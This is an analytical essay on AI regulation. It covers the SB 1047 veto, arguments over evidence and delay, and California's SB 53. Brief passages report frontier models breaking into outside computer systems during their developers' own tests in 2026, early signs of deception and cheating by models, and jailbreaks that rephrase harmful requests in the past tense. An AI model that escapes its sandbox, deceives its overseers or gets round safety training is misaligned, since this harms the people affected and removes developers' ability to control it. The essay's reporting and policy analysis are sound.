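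The bill defined critical harm to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity also counted.

The $500 million figure described the kind of disaster developers had to guard against, without making them automatically liable for one. The attorney general had to show that the developer had violated the law, for instance by failing to take reasonable care, but could sue over an imminent threat before anyone was hurt. The gravest violations carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum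 penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus any damages.

Most of this was process regulation. The main exception was a ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill left that judgement first to the developer and later to a court, and no agency had to approve a model in advance. Supporters therefore considered the bill modest. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called it the "bare minimum" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024).

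### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to which models the bill regulated. He argued that targeting expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. He added that the bill's standards did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that they were strict for even the most basic functions of a large system.

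The first objection described the bill accurately. A state agency could have revised the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the statute fixed the $100 million floor, so a cheap model would have stayed exempt however dangerous it was. But that is a reason to widen the bill, which conflicts with Newsom's complaint that it covered basic functions. The use-based rules he preferred resemble the EU's high-risk list, which does little about the danger that a model can help any user attack a power grid.

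Newsom vetoed the bill but wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities, and that on the day of the veto he announced a group of experts to help the state. The group published its final report in June 2025. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations and was "much narrower" than SB 1047.

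### The missing evidence

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a stronger case for delay in a letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy. The bill required developers to determine whether a model could cause critical harm, but they had no standardised tests for doing so with confidence. She added that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, while discrimination and misinformation were already hurting people. She also expected developers to stop releasing open-weight models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. A federal agency had just studied such models and advised monitoring them without restricting them.

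Lofgren was wrong to believe that the bill required a kill switch that would work on every copy of a model. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's possession. Lofgren's objection that the tests were immature is harder to answer. Wiener replied that a legislature that insists on fully settled standards will never legislate, and that the bill referred to evolving guidance so that its requirements could improve over time. But the release ban depended on those tests, and a developer could face penalties over a judgement that nobody yet knew how to make. Lofgren's objection is therefore much stronger against the ban than against requirements to publish a protocol or report incidents. She also supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers.

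Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that new rules are justified only for "marginal risk", the danger that AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Existing law already covers computer crime. The early internet created a new kind of threat, the self-spreading worm, and policy changed in response. Casado wrote that evidence of a comparable new threat from AI was still hypothetical. In 2019, people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security.

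SB 1047 already contained a version of this test, because it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Casado wanted researchers to establish the marginal risk before any new rule, while Wiener wanted a rule that made developers look for it. GPT-2 is little help in settling this question, since a weak model's harmlessness is no evidence about a much stronger one. As of January 2026, Casado was still arguing from marginal risk in a16z's *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It’s Used*.

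### Risks without a reliable probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a government should not rely on experts' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, even if it has no record of harm to use instead. They reason that forecasters can extrapolate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact from smaller impacts, but have no similar record for human extinction caused by AI.

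The best attempt to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI was a months-long tournament in 2022 in which participants tried to persuade each other, though few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3%. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, was 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

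A good track record doesn't show whose estimate to trust either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical but never goes below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet the two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and by little on each, so chance affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. Finding out which is better under a common scoring rule would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts if they answered separate sets of questions. A fairer comparison, on the same questions, removes most of the noise but still takes roughly 100,000 forecasts, more than any human forecaster makes.

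The law professor Matthew Tokson replied two weeks before the veto in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He notes that governments already regulate pandemics, genetic modification and climate change without precise odds. When a technology carries a nontrivial but unquantifiable risk of catastrophe, he recommends the "maximin" rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He also thinks estimates can have some basis, because one can split an extinction scenario into stages (developers build a supremely capable AI, its goals conflict with ours, it displaces us), look for precedents for each, and multiply the probabilities.

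Multiplying uncertain probabilities increases the uncertainty. If each of three stages has a probability between 10% and 50%, the product lies between 0.1% and 12.5%. Maximin also requires a rough probability judgement, because somebody must decide that a risk is "nontrivial". Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would increase the danger. If they might be right, both options have a terrible worst case, and maximin does not settle which to choose.

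Tokson is right that uncertainty alone is no reason to do nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this too, since they favour policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates. The dispute over extinction risk mattered less to SB 1047 than either essay suggests. Wiener said that extinction was not the bill's focus, and a $500 million cyberattack is far more ordinary. Its probability is still uncertain, but insurers and security agencies can draw on decades of smaller attacks to estimate it.

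### Ball's three conditions

In his 2024 essay *The Timing of AI Regulation*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball asked what would have to be true for waiting to be a mistake, and avoided the question of how likely a catastrophe is. Both sides largely agreed that existing models were not dangerous in the way the bill's authors feared, and the bill covered no model then available to the public. Legislators could therefore wait for the next models and act if those proved dangerous. Ball argued that this plan fails only if three conditions all hold.

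First, models must leap from causing hardly any harm to being able to cause a catastrophe. Ball found this the most believable of the three. The damage from a cyberattack depends on the target's value as well as the attacker's skill, so a model that becomes useful for hacking could do a great deal of harm at once. He was less worried about biological weapons, because an attacker also needs equipment and must carry out many physical steps.

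Second, the dangerous model must be uncontrolled. Ball saw four ways this could happen:

- The most advanced model is released with open weights from the start. Training one cost billions of dollars, and he thought only a fanatic would spend that much and then give away something catastrophic.
- A company that keeps its model on its own servers controls it badly. Ball expected companies to notice misuse, because a customer has to get round the model's safeguards and leaves a trail of suspicious requests.
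- Open-weight developers such as Meta soon match the leaders and release the same dangerous capability. Ball thought their investors, staff and own testing would stop them.
- A hostile group or state builds such a model itself. Ball considered this possible, but a Californian lawsuit would not deter Hamas or the Chinese government.

Third, governments would have to remain indifferent while all this happened, which Ball thought would take 6 to 18 months. He did not believe they would. American governments had taken control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and the Defense Production Act gave the president sweeping powers over industry. He also expected evidence of danger to prompt the federal government to act, which was better placed than California to regulate frontier models, and to lead to a better-designed law.

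Government failure is more likely once the first two conditions hold, because a sudden leap gives officials less time and a model outside anyone's control gives them fewer ways to respond. The argument is attractive because multiplying three probabilities gives a small number, but treating the conditions as independent makes that number too small. If their probabilities were 50%, 30% and 20%, independent conditions would all hold only 3% of the time. If the chance of government failure rises to 60% once the first two hold, the total is 9%.

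The third condition is also too narrow, because indifference is only one way a government can fail to adopt a workable measure before the harm occurs. A government can be alarmed and still act too late or act badly.

### The conditions against the record

On the first condition, Ball judged the timing well. In a June 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he said that he had expected models with frightening hacking abilities in late 2025 or early 2026, and that they had arrived roughly then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a survey's median predictions with the results for 2025 and found them about right on hard mathematics and fairly close on computer use and software engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Cyber capability therefore grew faster than most of the surveyed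 forecasters had expected, but that is not a jump from harmless to catastrophic. No publicly known AI break-in of 2026 did damage anywhere near $500 million. That may be because the models could not do it, because their developers restricted them, or because nobody capable tried.

The second condition looks weaker in some respects and stronger in others. The most capable models did not begin as open-weight releases, and Ball said in June that open models had a "distinct lag" and worsening economics, which supports his 2024 view. But if open developers eventually release the same capability, the lag only postpones the problem. Ball was confident partly because he expected the Chinese government to find such a model as threatening as anyone else would. By 2026 he thought Beijing had so far worried more about jobs than about catastrophes, and he had wrongly predicted that the Chinese company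 DeepSeek would stop publishing its best model by the end of March.

Ball was most clearly wrong about companies' control of their own models. He had pictured a customer misusing a model while the company monitored its use. In the break-ins of summer 2026, leading companies' models got into outside systems during the companies' own tests, with no malicious customer involved, so monitoring customers would not have prevented them. SB 1047 would have required security and shutdown measures before training began, and its reporting requirement had no exception for testing. The harm was small, so the break-ins do not meet Ball's condition of an uncontrolled model capable of catastrophe, but they show that control could fail at the companies he trusted most. No one can tell from the public record whether a hostile state has secretly built a dangerous model.

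By early May 2026, the exceptional hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had worried Vice President JD Vance enough that he summoned the heads of the AI companies. *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (Pethokoukis, 2026) recounts that an administration that had promised to remove obstacles for the industry was now considering formal oversight. An executive order then set up voluntary testing of models for 30 days before release, mainly under the intelligence agencies. The government also imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes an administration that regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Ball had written in 2024, as reassurance, that a threatened government "tends to lash out aggressively", and these events fit his prediction.

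His expectation of a federal law has not come true. When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". More than two years later, Congress has passed none of the major bills on frontier models. Wiener's pessimism has proved more accurate. He had told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law since computers used floppy disks.

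The states acted instead, and California's second attempt, SB 53, gives some support to the idea that delay improves laws. Project Liberty (2025) reported that Wiener wrote to Google, Meta, OpenAI and others in July 2025 to ask for their views. Most companies stayed neutral, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. But SB 53 became law in September 2025, before the hacking models arrived, so it owed more to expert advice and negotiation than to new evidence of danger. It also left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing dangerous models. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

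Nobody can say whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-ins, because it never took effect. An annual auditor might have found the faulty test set-ups, or might have checked only the paperwork.

### Ball's later positions

Ball remained open to some regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, July 2025) argued that frontier rules should apply to large AI developers, whatever the particular model or use. This partly answers Newsom's objection because the rules would cover a large developer's cheap but dangerous model, though not a small company's.

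By then Ball had joined the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Project Liberty describes him as a key figure in the push for a moratorium on AI regulation. Yet after leaving government in 2025 he supported SB 53, and in June 2026 he praised the transparency rules that California, New York and Illinois were converging on.

Ball's reasons for caution also changed. In 2024 he had stressed that the danger was unproven. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at upwards of 80%. He also said that AI companies had some responsibility for preventing foreseeable misuse, because suing a terrorist after a pandemic would do little good. He now worried mainly that "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that an early rule could commit society to a bad arrangement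 before anyone understands the problem. This applies Collingridge's concern about correctability to statutes. Ball's own proposal for oversight by licensed private bodies takes account of this concern. *Liability for misuse of models* describes the plan as a transitional regime, to be replaced once there are more data on real-world risks.

By June 2026 he was warning that the government had overcorrected. The details of the new testing programme were to be classified, so officials could test models the public did not know existed against secret standards. He feared that the state would monopolise frontier AI, with grave consequences for civil liberties.

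In the same interview he discussed his move to OpenAI, where he would lead a team on frontier AI policy. He kept the right to publish independently, but he now works for a company that the rules would bind, which is relevant to judging his later views. He joined partly because he expects companies' most consequential decisions to be about using their models internally before release, when rules triggered by release do not apply. Many of SB 1047's duties, by contrast, would have started before training.

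### How much time forecasters thought there was

Waiting is a sensible plan only if people can tell roughly how long they can safely wait. Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of extinction but think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, because people can check them. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

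| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025: 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on the LiveCodeBench Pro programming test by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026 |

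Todd was more bullish than most forecasters on both benchmarks. One of his explanations is that he misread the shape of progress. A rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every four months, it is only 16% after a year, and an official could reasonably conclude that the models are still bad at the task. Eight months later it is 64%. Someone who watches only the score could therefore mistake steady improvement for the sudden leap in Ball's first condition.

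On the other side, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now, so fast-rising benchmark scores do not mean that society is changing at the same speed. The boldest forecasters also overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of extremely rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At those rates, something they expected in a year takes 16 to 18 months. Todd also chose which predictions to score, and several concern tests that AI companies work hard to do well on.

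Some people foresaw the timing, as Ball did for hacking. But a legislator in 2024 had no reliable way to know that Ball would be right about this and the median researcher wrong by nearly three decades about mathematics. Forecasts for the coming year were often usable, and Todd says his own improved after he corrected his mistakes, but legislators need to look further ahead because passing a law can take years. Wiener published the outline of SB 1047 in September 2023, and California had no frontier law until SB 53 two years later. A president can impose export controls in 90 minutes, so a government that misjudges how much time it has left will probably use emergency powers of the kind Ball now objects to.

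## The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and 15 other researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks it addresses should meet a high standard. They warned that a major law could do more harm than good if its drafters do not clearly understand the risk. The group included Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Alondra Nelson, who had overseen the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

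They did not define "highly committal", but it most naturally means a measure that costs a lot or is hard to undo, such as a ban on releasing a class of models. The rule makes sense on that reading, because a mistake does more harm when nobody can reverse it. The group also wanted evidence for the details of a law. Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act both rely on compute thresholds, and the group found no solid evidence for the values chosen.

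### What would count as evidence

In July 2025 the group, with a few new members, returned to the subject in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in the journal *Science* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They point out that policy fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health agencies mostly want randomised trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also use theory, such as macroeconomic forecasts. The choice of standard matters a great deal for AI, because the evidence on models escaping human control comes almost entirely from theory and laboratory experiments.

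The article does not choose between these standards. It asks for evidence that is credible and that officials can act on, and recommends studying marginal risk, the test that Casado had used to argue against new rules. It is more specific about policies that would produce evidence:

- Governments should encourage developers to have outsiders test models before release. The testers should disclose who paid them, how long they had and whether they were free to publish bad results.
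- Major companies should have to publish their safety frameworks and test results, because journalists and academics often find harms before officials do.
- Governments should collect reports of harm after release, as the US cybersecurity agency does for attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Researchers who study models in good faith should have legal protection. To measure misuse they often have to get round a model's safeguards, which breaks most companies' terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

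The article also recommends defences that are useful with or without AI, such as controls on the suppliers of biological materials.

### Why evidence arrives slowly

The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, which recommends no particular policy, attributes the "evidence dilemma" to two gaps in knowledge. The scientific gap is that researchers cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from tests. In one study, models that developers had tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as other models on standard benchmarks. In another, people got round safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense.

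The other gap is between companies and everyone else. Developers know what data they used and which problems came up in training, and their best internal models are stronger than the ones outsiders can study. Outsiders also cannot afford to repeat the work. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

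Some obstacles would remain even with better evidence. Bengio and colleagues add that a company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and that the people an AI system harms are often not its customers.

Some of the missing evidence has since arrived. When the report came out, Bengio told Transformer that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year" (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). The article lists early signs of deception and cheating by frontier models among the new findings. Legislators who had waited since 2024 therefore learned something, though mostly from tests that companies and researchers had chosen to run and publish.

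### The objection that the evidence is skewed

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence, but they argue that the existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. A high standard of evidence will therefore exclude some dangers for reasons unrelated to their size.

Companies disclose selectively, and they also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that if an engineer describes a design flaw in an email, an opposing lawyer may later show it to a jury. Ford lost a well-known case in California partly because of such internal documents.

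Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. Openly insulting statements about an ethnic group are easy to detect and train out of a model, but subtler bias in the words it associates with different people tends to remain after that training. One review found that many benchmarks meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly reflected its general ability. Types of failure that have never happened are also hard to measure, because there is no data on them.

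AI researchers come from a few countries and have mostly benefited from technology, so they may overlook problems elsewhere, such as caste bias in India. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study of 100 prominent AI papers, only 2% of which mentioned any negative potential of the work. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 largest contributors to the field's main conference in 2023. In another study that Hiscott cites, 88% of AI faculty at a handful of prestigious universities had at some point worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

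These figures show that companies have many opportunities to influence research. They don't measure how far the findings have shifted, and they don't always show in which direction. Hiscott mentions a cynical theory that AI executives exaggerate the dangers so that regulators will depend on them for guidance. An official who suspects bias therefore can't assume that every risk is larger than the published evidence suggests, but more disclosure helps whether the bias overstates or understates the risks.

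Casper and colleagues applied the same suspicion to the 2024 proposal. They wrote that five of its 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks, Together AI and World Labs. In October 2024 the group behind the proposal added a note that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", without naming them. The Science article lists many of these ties by name.

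The omission was a real fault in a document that urged legislators to be careful about costly regulation. But it does not make the argument wrong, and Nelson and Narayanan, who are not among the five, also supported that argument.

### What evidence companies give to regulators

Part of the claim about industry influence can be checked against *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026). US agencies usually invite written public comments when they plan a rule or want information. The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests from 10 federal agencies, then removed duplicates, attachments and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against a sample they had labelled by hand.

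The researchers found that, in comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, governments and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, and businesses mostly cited websites. They had reason to expect the opposite, that companies would flood regulators with technical material, a tactic known as "information capture".

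Nearly 42% of all citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Among the commenters whose self-citations the study measured, more than half cited their own organisation's work at least once, but only 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities.

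Tran and colleagues conclude that companies' thin citations conflict with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, and suggest that those calls may be a way to delay regulation. The data support the first point better than the second. A citation count does not measure a comment's accuracy, and the "website" category can include a company's technical reports. The study also does not cover lobbying or testimony to Congress, where companies have more influence. Its results do fit the complaint that companies keep information to themselves, since they know more about their models than anyone else but put comparatively little documented evidence on the public record.

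It is also unclear how much the comments matter. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text.

### Fifteen ways to get more evidence

If the evidence is incomplete because companies do not have to produce it, a government can pass a law requiring them to. All 15 measures that Casper and colleagues propose are process rules, and none depends on knowing which risk is most serious.

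The first is a public institute that studies AI risks and tests models. Nine more require developers of frontier models to document something:

- the model's existence, by registering it with the government even if the company never releases it
- its intended uses and basic facts such as its size
- the company's own risk assessment
- a risk assessment by an independent outsider
- the company's plan to reduce the risks
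- the model's uses and effects after release
- security measures against theft
- the computing power used, and where it is located
- any procedure for shutting the model down

Two measures are meant to keep developers honest in their documentation. Developers would give the full documents to the authorities and a redacted version to the public, and courts could compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors. The remaining three measures are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to report incidents.

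The documentation duties counter the lawyers' advice to write nothing down, because a company that must record a danger can no longer protect itself by keeping no record. Once the record exists, ignoring the danger becomes riskier than dealing with it.

Casper and colleagues checked the EU and six countries against the list in February 2025. The totals below count their entries.

| Jurisdiction | In place | Partial or only proposed | Missing |
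|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Canada | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |

No jurisdiction let courts compare companies' documents in the way they proposed.

Two rows were overstated even then. The table treats Brazil's AI bill as enacted, but only the Senate had passed it. Canada's proposed AI act had died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, so its four partial entries should have been blank.

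Other entries have changed since. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. Most of the EU's entries described duties that did not yet apply in February 2025, and those on high-risk uses still do not. In the United States, the federal testing institute survived but was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and California's SB 53 now requires some of the missing reports. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to know how useful the new reporting rules are. The table can't be used to judge this either, because it records only whether a duty exists, not whether anyone learns from it.

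The obvious objection to the 15 items is their cost. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is far cheaper than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to some of the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. That is a good answer for the largest companies but less convincing for small ones. The items also vary widely in cost, from filling in a form to register a model to an independent risk assessment, which requires access to the model and weeks of expert work.

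Companies also fear that reports will lead to heavier rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this happens, but argue that legislators would be acting because the evidence persuaded them, and that a democracy should not be shielded from information about the products it uses. Hiscott adds that legislators would still have to pass those rules separately. These replies work for legislatures but not for courts. If judges compare developers' documents, a company whose precautions fall behind its competitors' could lose a lawsuit without any new vote. The comparison would then set a minimum standard of safety, which is close to substantive regulation.

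### The tobacco and climate comparisons

Casper and colleagues illustrate how old the demand for more proof is by printing three quotations without names and asking readers to guess which is about AI. In one, about tobacco, a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In another, the physicist Fred Singer wrote in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third, about AI, is from the 2024 letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

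They also quote S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped its campaign to delay action on smoking before he broke with the company. "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay," he wrote.

The quotations show that people can misuse a reasonable-sounding standard and that officials should ask who benefits from a delay, but they don't show that the standard is always wrong. By 1965 the doctor was asking for evidence that largely existed, because the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer in men. But Lofgren's claim that there was little evidence of mass casualties from AI was accurate when she made it. Transformer, a publication that favoured a legal framework for AI, conceded in 2024 that a similar claim was "broadly true".

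Tobacco also harmed people one at a time, so epidemiologists could compare millions of smokers with non-smokers. Delay led to many deaths, but it also produced better data. A single catastrophe caused by AI would not provide many cases to compare.

Climate change is the closer comparison, since in 1990 most of the damage lay in the future and the case for action depended on forecasts. But climate scientists could calculate from well-understood physics how greenhouse gases trap heat, and nobody has an equally reliable theory of what a more capable AI model will do. The ozone layer is a more useful precedent. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway write that the prediction led people to look for it. A forecast may be too uncertain to justify banning a product but still justify measuring the product's effects.

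The industries also behave differently. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about dangers their own reports described. Several leaders of AI companies talk openly about the danger of their products, although, as Hiscott points out, their companies have become more secretive about research. The comparison with tobacco therefore fits AI companies' handling of specific findings better than their public statements about risk in general.

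### How often early warnings were wrong

The warnings about tobacco and climate were right, but a fair test also needs cases in which governments acted on a danger that turned out not to exist. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature and interviewed experts for alleged false alarms. They found 88 and judged that only four were in fact false alarms.

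Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner summarised the work in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Irish Environment lists the four false alarms as the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. There was evidence of a real risk in about 30 of the other cases. The rest included risks that were still uncertain, warnings that never led to regulation, and rules that reduced one danger while increasing another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced".

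Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but rejected the method. He argued that Hansen and colleagues used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as "real". If many of those risks proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise well above four.

Of the 88 accusations of false alarm that the review examined, four, or 4.5%, held up. Measuring how often precautionary rules are mistaken would require a list of all such rules, including those that nobody complained about. The review gives good reason to distrust lists of regulatory blunders, but it does not show how likely an early AI law is to be a mistake.

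Two of the four genuine false alarms show how much the harm depends on the government's response. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu epidemic that never came, and the response led to some deaths, according to the European Environment Agency chapter. In 1977 US regulators proposed a ban on saccharin after studies linked it to tumours in rats. Congress suspended the ban, so saccharin stayed on sale, but it required a warning label and asked for more research. Scientists later concluded that the rats' tumours had a cause that did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

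### What remains in dispute

The two camps are closer than their exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions, and Bommasani and Casper both helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The Science article cites Casper's paper and acknowledges that the tobacco industry exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation. It does not repeat the 2024 demand for a high evidentiary standard. Both camps want testing before release, more disclosure and incident reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points of agreement among AI researchers, also asks policymakers to establish "evidence-generating reporting" by frontier developers.

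The two camps still disagree about compute thresholds. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues wanted rigorous studies before legislators decided which models a rule should cover. Casper and colleagues would use a crude threshold now for registration and reporting. Both accept that a ban may have to wait for better evidence, but neither has specified how much evidence it would need.

Under the 2024 proposal, researchers and officials would draw up a blueprint in advance that matches possible developments, such as a new model capability or a documented harm, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree on what to do if it does. Casper and colleagues called the milestones for this work "unworkably vague". Transformer suggested making them concrete with "if-then commitments", which some companies had begun to adopt. For example, if a model could replace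 an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to keep the weights safe from terrorists and make sure determined users could not get such advice.

Transformer wanted the law to require such commitments but let companies decide their content for the time being, because nobody knew enough to set the triggers in statute. It also warned that if legislators started work only after a model had reached a trigger, a law might take another 24 months.

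An if-then rule also has to specify who must prove what. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests had not shown that the models would help, either, so a law that took effect only on proof of danger would have required nothing of these companies. A law that made developers prove their models safe would have required the safeguards, but it might also apply to many harmless models, because developers cannot prove them safe with today's tests.

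## California's SB 53 and the AI break-ins of 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them, and tell the state if something goes badly wrong, which avoids the problem of who must prove that a model is safe or dangerous. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence that later regulation will need. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, also presents SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, because the state acts early, mainly to learn.

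It is therefore fairest to judge such a law by what officials and the public have learned from it. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That summer, models from four companies got into other organisations' computers.

### What developers must do

The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) includes the computing used for later fine-tuning in that total. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

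The duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
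- evaded the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it handles these risks. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. The law doesn't set the threshold for dangerous capabilities or specify which safeguards are sufficient, but a company that breaks its published framework is in violation of the law.

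A real weakness of SB 53 is that a company can also rewrite its framework, even to drop safety commitments, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a safety index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines.

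Whenever a frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

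Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

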